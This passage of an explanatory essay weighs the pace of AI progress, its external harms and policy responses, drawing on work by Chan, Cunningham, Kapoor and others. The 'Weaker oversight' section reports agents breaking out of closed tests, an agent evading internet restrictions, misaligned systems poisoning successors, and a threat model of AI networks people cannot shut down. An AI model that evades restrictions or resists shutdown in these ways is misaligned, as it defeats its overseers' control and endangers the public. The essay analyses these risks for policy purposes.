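Lifland thought Kapoor's forecast was plausible but less likely than continued rapid progress. *AI 2027* describes a superintelligence that arrives within a couple of years and can do most economically valuable work. In the scenario, profit and rivalry between the United States and China push governments to remove obstacles, for instance by creating special economic zones. An AI worker that can learn a company's systems on its own might also require less reorganisation than electric motors did.

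So far, Kapoor's view fits the wider economy better than Lifland's. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. But inside AI companies, models came to write most of the code in little more than a year. Software firms with ideal data, expert staff and strong incentives can evidently adopt AI much faster than other firms do.

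Slow adoption delays benefits more reliably than it delays harm, because a hospital needs staff, money and legal approval before it can use a new system, while a criminal needs only access to one. Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's agents to be harmed by them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a strong objection to forecasts of sudden economic growth, but a weaker reassurance about harm to outsiders. They partly recognise this, since they want governments to make society more resilient to AI's harms, whatever the pace of progress.

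### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could also become much better at improving AI without becoming much more useful for other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback loop to continue.

Broad capabilities can also accelerate only if gains in algorithmic efficiency keep carrying over to them. The table shows an invented case in which the gains carry over less each year.

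| Year | Rise in algorithmic efficiency | Broad gain from each 1% rise | Rise in broad capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.25% | 5% |
| 3 | 40% | 0.125% | 5% |

Algorithmic efficiency accelerates, but broad capabilities keep growing at the same rate. Capabilities would accelerate only if the figures in the middle column fell more slowly than efficiency growth rose.

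Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. It would probably concentrate on work where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, while progress in messier fields stayed slow. They acknowledge that a narrow system might find a way for models to learn efficiently from experience, which could quickly broaden the acceleration.

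A narrow acceleration could still have large external effects. Hacking involves programming, and an agent can usually tell whether an attack has worked. The same skills help defenders find and repair flaws, but people outside the laboratories might face much stronger attacks on their computers well before AI produced the medicines or economic growth that would compensate them.

### What speed adds

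Suppose AI will eventually replace ten million jobs, and half a million of the people in those jobs retire or quit each year. Over 20 years, employers could make the change by leaving vacancies unfilled, but if the same change took two years, nine million people would lose their jobs. Cunningham and colleagues compare rapid job loss from AI with the China shock, the loss of American manufacturing jobs when imports from China surged.

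Speed itself can therefore be a negative externality. A laboratory that finishes a powerful system a year early gains a year of revenue and leaves everyone else a year less to prepare. Schools, hospitals and governments never agreed to the earlier date, and the laboratory does not pay for their hurried adjustment.

Chan and colleagues expect that an intelligence explosion could also bring medical cures and new manufacturing methods forward by years or decades. If a drug would save 100,000 lives a year, having it five years sooner would save 500,000 more lives. Most of this benefit would go to people outside the laboratory. But clinical trials and factories would limit how much earlier the drug could arrive, even if AI designed it in a day.

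Chan and colleagues identify three ways an intelligence explosion would increase risks: it would give people less time to adapt, weaken oversight of AI, and weaken checks on power.

#### Less time to adapt

The danger is greatest where AI speeds up a threat more than the defence against it. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help design both, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture vaccines, transport them and give them to one person at a time.

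In a hypothetical case, a threat takes 24 months to develop, all of it thinking work. Its countermeasure takes six months to design and 12 months to manufacture. If both sides start together, the countermeasure is ready six months before the threat. The table shows what happens when AI speeds up thinking but not manufacturing.

| Speed of thinking work | Threat ready after | Countermeasure ready after | Countermeasure arrives |
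|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 24 months | 18 months | 6 months early |
| 1.5 times | 16 months | 16 months | At the same time |
| 2 times | 12 months | 15 months | 3 months late |
| 10 times | 2.4 months | 12.6 months | 10.2 months late |
| Unlimited | Immediately | 12 months | 12 months late |

Any speed-up of more than 1.5 times leaves the defenders late, so this kind of problem can arise without an intelligence explosion. At ten times the normal speed, the countermeasure would arrive in time only if manufacturing took less than two months. Governments could manufacture it that quickly if they built the factories before the threat appeared.

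The danger is smaller than in the example if the threat also needs physical work. If ten of the threat's 24 months of development were laboratory work that AI could not accelerate, a tenfold speed-up in thinking would leave the countermeasure about five weeks late instead of ten months late.

Defenders do much better when their work is digital too. If the countermeasure were a software repair that took 18 months of thinking and no manufacturing, a tenfold speed-up would shorten this to 1.8 months. The repair would still arrive before the threat, but the margin would shrink from six months to 18 days, so a small human delay could make it late. If one of the 18 months were for customers to install the repair, and that month did not get shorter, the repair would arrive nine days late. Chan and colleagues expect defences to be able to keep pace in computer security, but they make the same qualification.

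#### Weaker oversight

As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the skill to fix them. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could "poison" its successors by building the same goals into them. Developers might use other AI systems as supervisors, but nobody yet knows how to make such supervisors reliable.

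Faster AI development would make oversight harder even with the same number of supervisors. If an outside evaluation takes six weeks and a new model appears every six months, evaluators have more than four months to act on the results before the next model arrives. But if a new model appears every three weeks, the results describe a system two generations old. Faster testing would help, but some failures appear only after a system has been in use for weeks or months.

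The 2026 incidents show that agents can already break out of a supposedly closed test, but not that they can survive for long outside their operators' computers. Chan and colleagues think more capable systems might survive there and form networks that people would struggle to shut down. At the extreme, they say, people could lose control permanently or die out. There is little direct evidence for this claim about future systems, but harm on that scale would fall almost entirely on people who had no part in building them.

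#### Weaker checks on power

Companies, courts, parliaments and rival states can restrain one another only while none can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the rest. Chan and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in military research or cyberattacks into a decisive one. A rival that expected this might start a war by attacking first.

A leader who wants to seize power inside a country currently needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they may refuse. If machines did their jobs, the leader would need fewer people to agree. Someone with secret access to the best AI systems might also use them to persuade key decision-makers.

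Openly available models would limit these dangers if they kept catching up with the leader within weeks, but they would also give dangerous abilities to more people.

### Reasons for doubt

Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the paper describes an intelligence explosion as "far from certain". Chan and colleagues also doubt parts of their own account of its effects. AI might surpass people at mathematics or hacking long before it surpasses them in general, which would give society more time. Even a generally superhuman system might not accelerate other technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

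AI could also help people respond by speeding up safety research and helping groups reach agreement, and in some fields it might help defenders more than attackers. But these gains may not come before the dangers they address. For example, a model that can design viruses might arrive a few months before the safeguards against its misuse.

Some delays outside the laboratory would hold back benefits more than harms. Slow experiments would delay a new drug and a new weapon alike, but slow manufacturing would delay a vaccine more than a virus, and slow regulation would delay law-abiding companies more than criminals. These delays therefore make rapid economic growth less likely without reducing external harm by the same proportion.

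### Preparing before the acceleration starts

Chan and colleagues argue that normal policymaking would be too slow once an intelligence explosion had begun. They want governments to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence appears.

| Aim | Examples |
|---|---|
| See what is happening | Reports on the pace of AI progress and the automation of research; auditors who work inside AI companies |
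| Steer and limit it | Safety conditions for further development; isolated computers for risky work; the ability to pause particular research in data centres |
| Help society adapt | Emergency plans; medical countermeasures; AI tools with which citizens can detect and contest unlawful uses of AI |

Better information would be useful whether or not an intelligence explosion follows, and the burden of collecting it would be small compared with the harm from a mistaken policy. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what the companies must report. They cite the American nuclear regulator, which keeps inspectors at power plants, as a model for embedded auditors.

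Limits on progress are harder to design. Regulators would need to measure capability well to enforce the "speed limit on capabilities growth" that Chan and colleagues suggest. A limit on an overall benchmark score might miss a sudden gain in one dangerous skill, but a limit on every skill would hold back useful work. Governments could also abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

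Helping society adapt doesn't require anyone to predict the pace of AI correctly. Spare vaccine factories, for example, would also be valuable in a natural pandemic. But factories and emergency plans don't make an AI company pay for the risks it creates, so they reduce the harm without giving the company a reason to be more careful.

### The dispute over slowing AI

By September 2026, some leaders of AI laboratories were asking for a slower pace. Dario Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators can make risks more visible, but they do not in themselves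 slow AI development.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company later paused training of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) links the later pause to an agent that had evaded restrictions on 20 September. These pauses show that a company will stop when it loses control of its own systems, but they are not evidence that it would stop merely to give outsiders more time. Outsiders would get most of the benefit of such a pause, while the company would lose ground to its rivals.

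Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's own delay of a model. His example supports the view that companies sometimes act responsibly without coordination, but it doesn't address the concern that each company takes too little account of harm to others. Meta's vice president of AI research, Dawn Song, is one of Chan's co-authors, though Stan notes that they all wrote in a personal capacity.

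President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown more directly, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) describes his split with some of the industry's leaders.

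Local opposition may slow AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because residents resisted them. Blocking data centres is a crude way to reduce the risks of advanced AI, because it delays useful and dangerous systems equally and may just move construction elsewhere.

The strongest argument against slowing down is that people would have to wait longer for AI's benefits. If AI would lead to treatments that save 100,000 lives a year, a six-month delay would lead to 50,000 more deaths. Those who favour a pause have to show that it would prevent at least as much harm. If a catastrophe would kill 100 million people, a pause would have to lower its probability by 0.05 percentage points to prevent as many expected deaths as the delay caused.

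A pause in training new models might delay new medical treatments by less than the length of the pause, because scientists could keep using existing models and clinical trials could continue. But a pause might not lower the risk if a less careful rival used the time to catch up, or if nobody used it to improve safeguards. A pause is easiest to justify when it is short, applies to the most dangerous work, covers the main competitors and gives people time to finish a particular defence. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways now to verify agreements to pause, because competitors are unlikely to slow down together if they can't check on one another.
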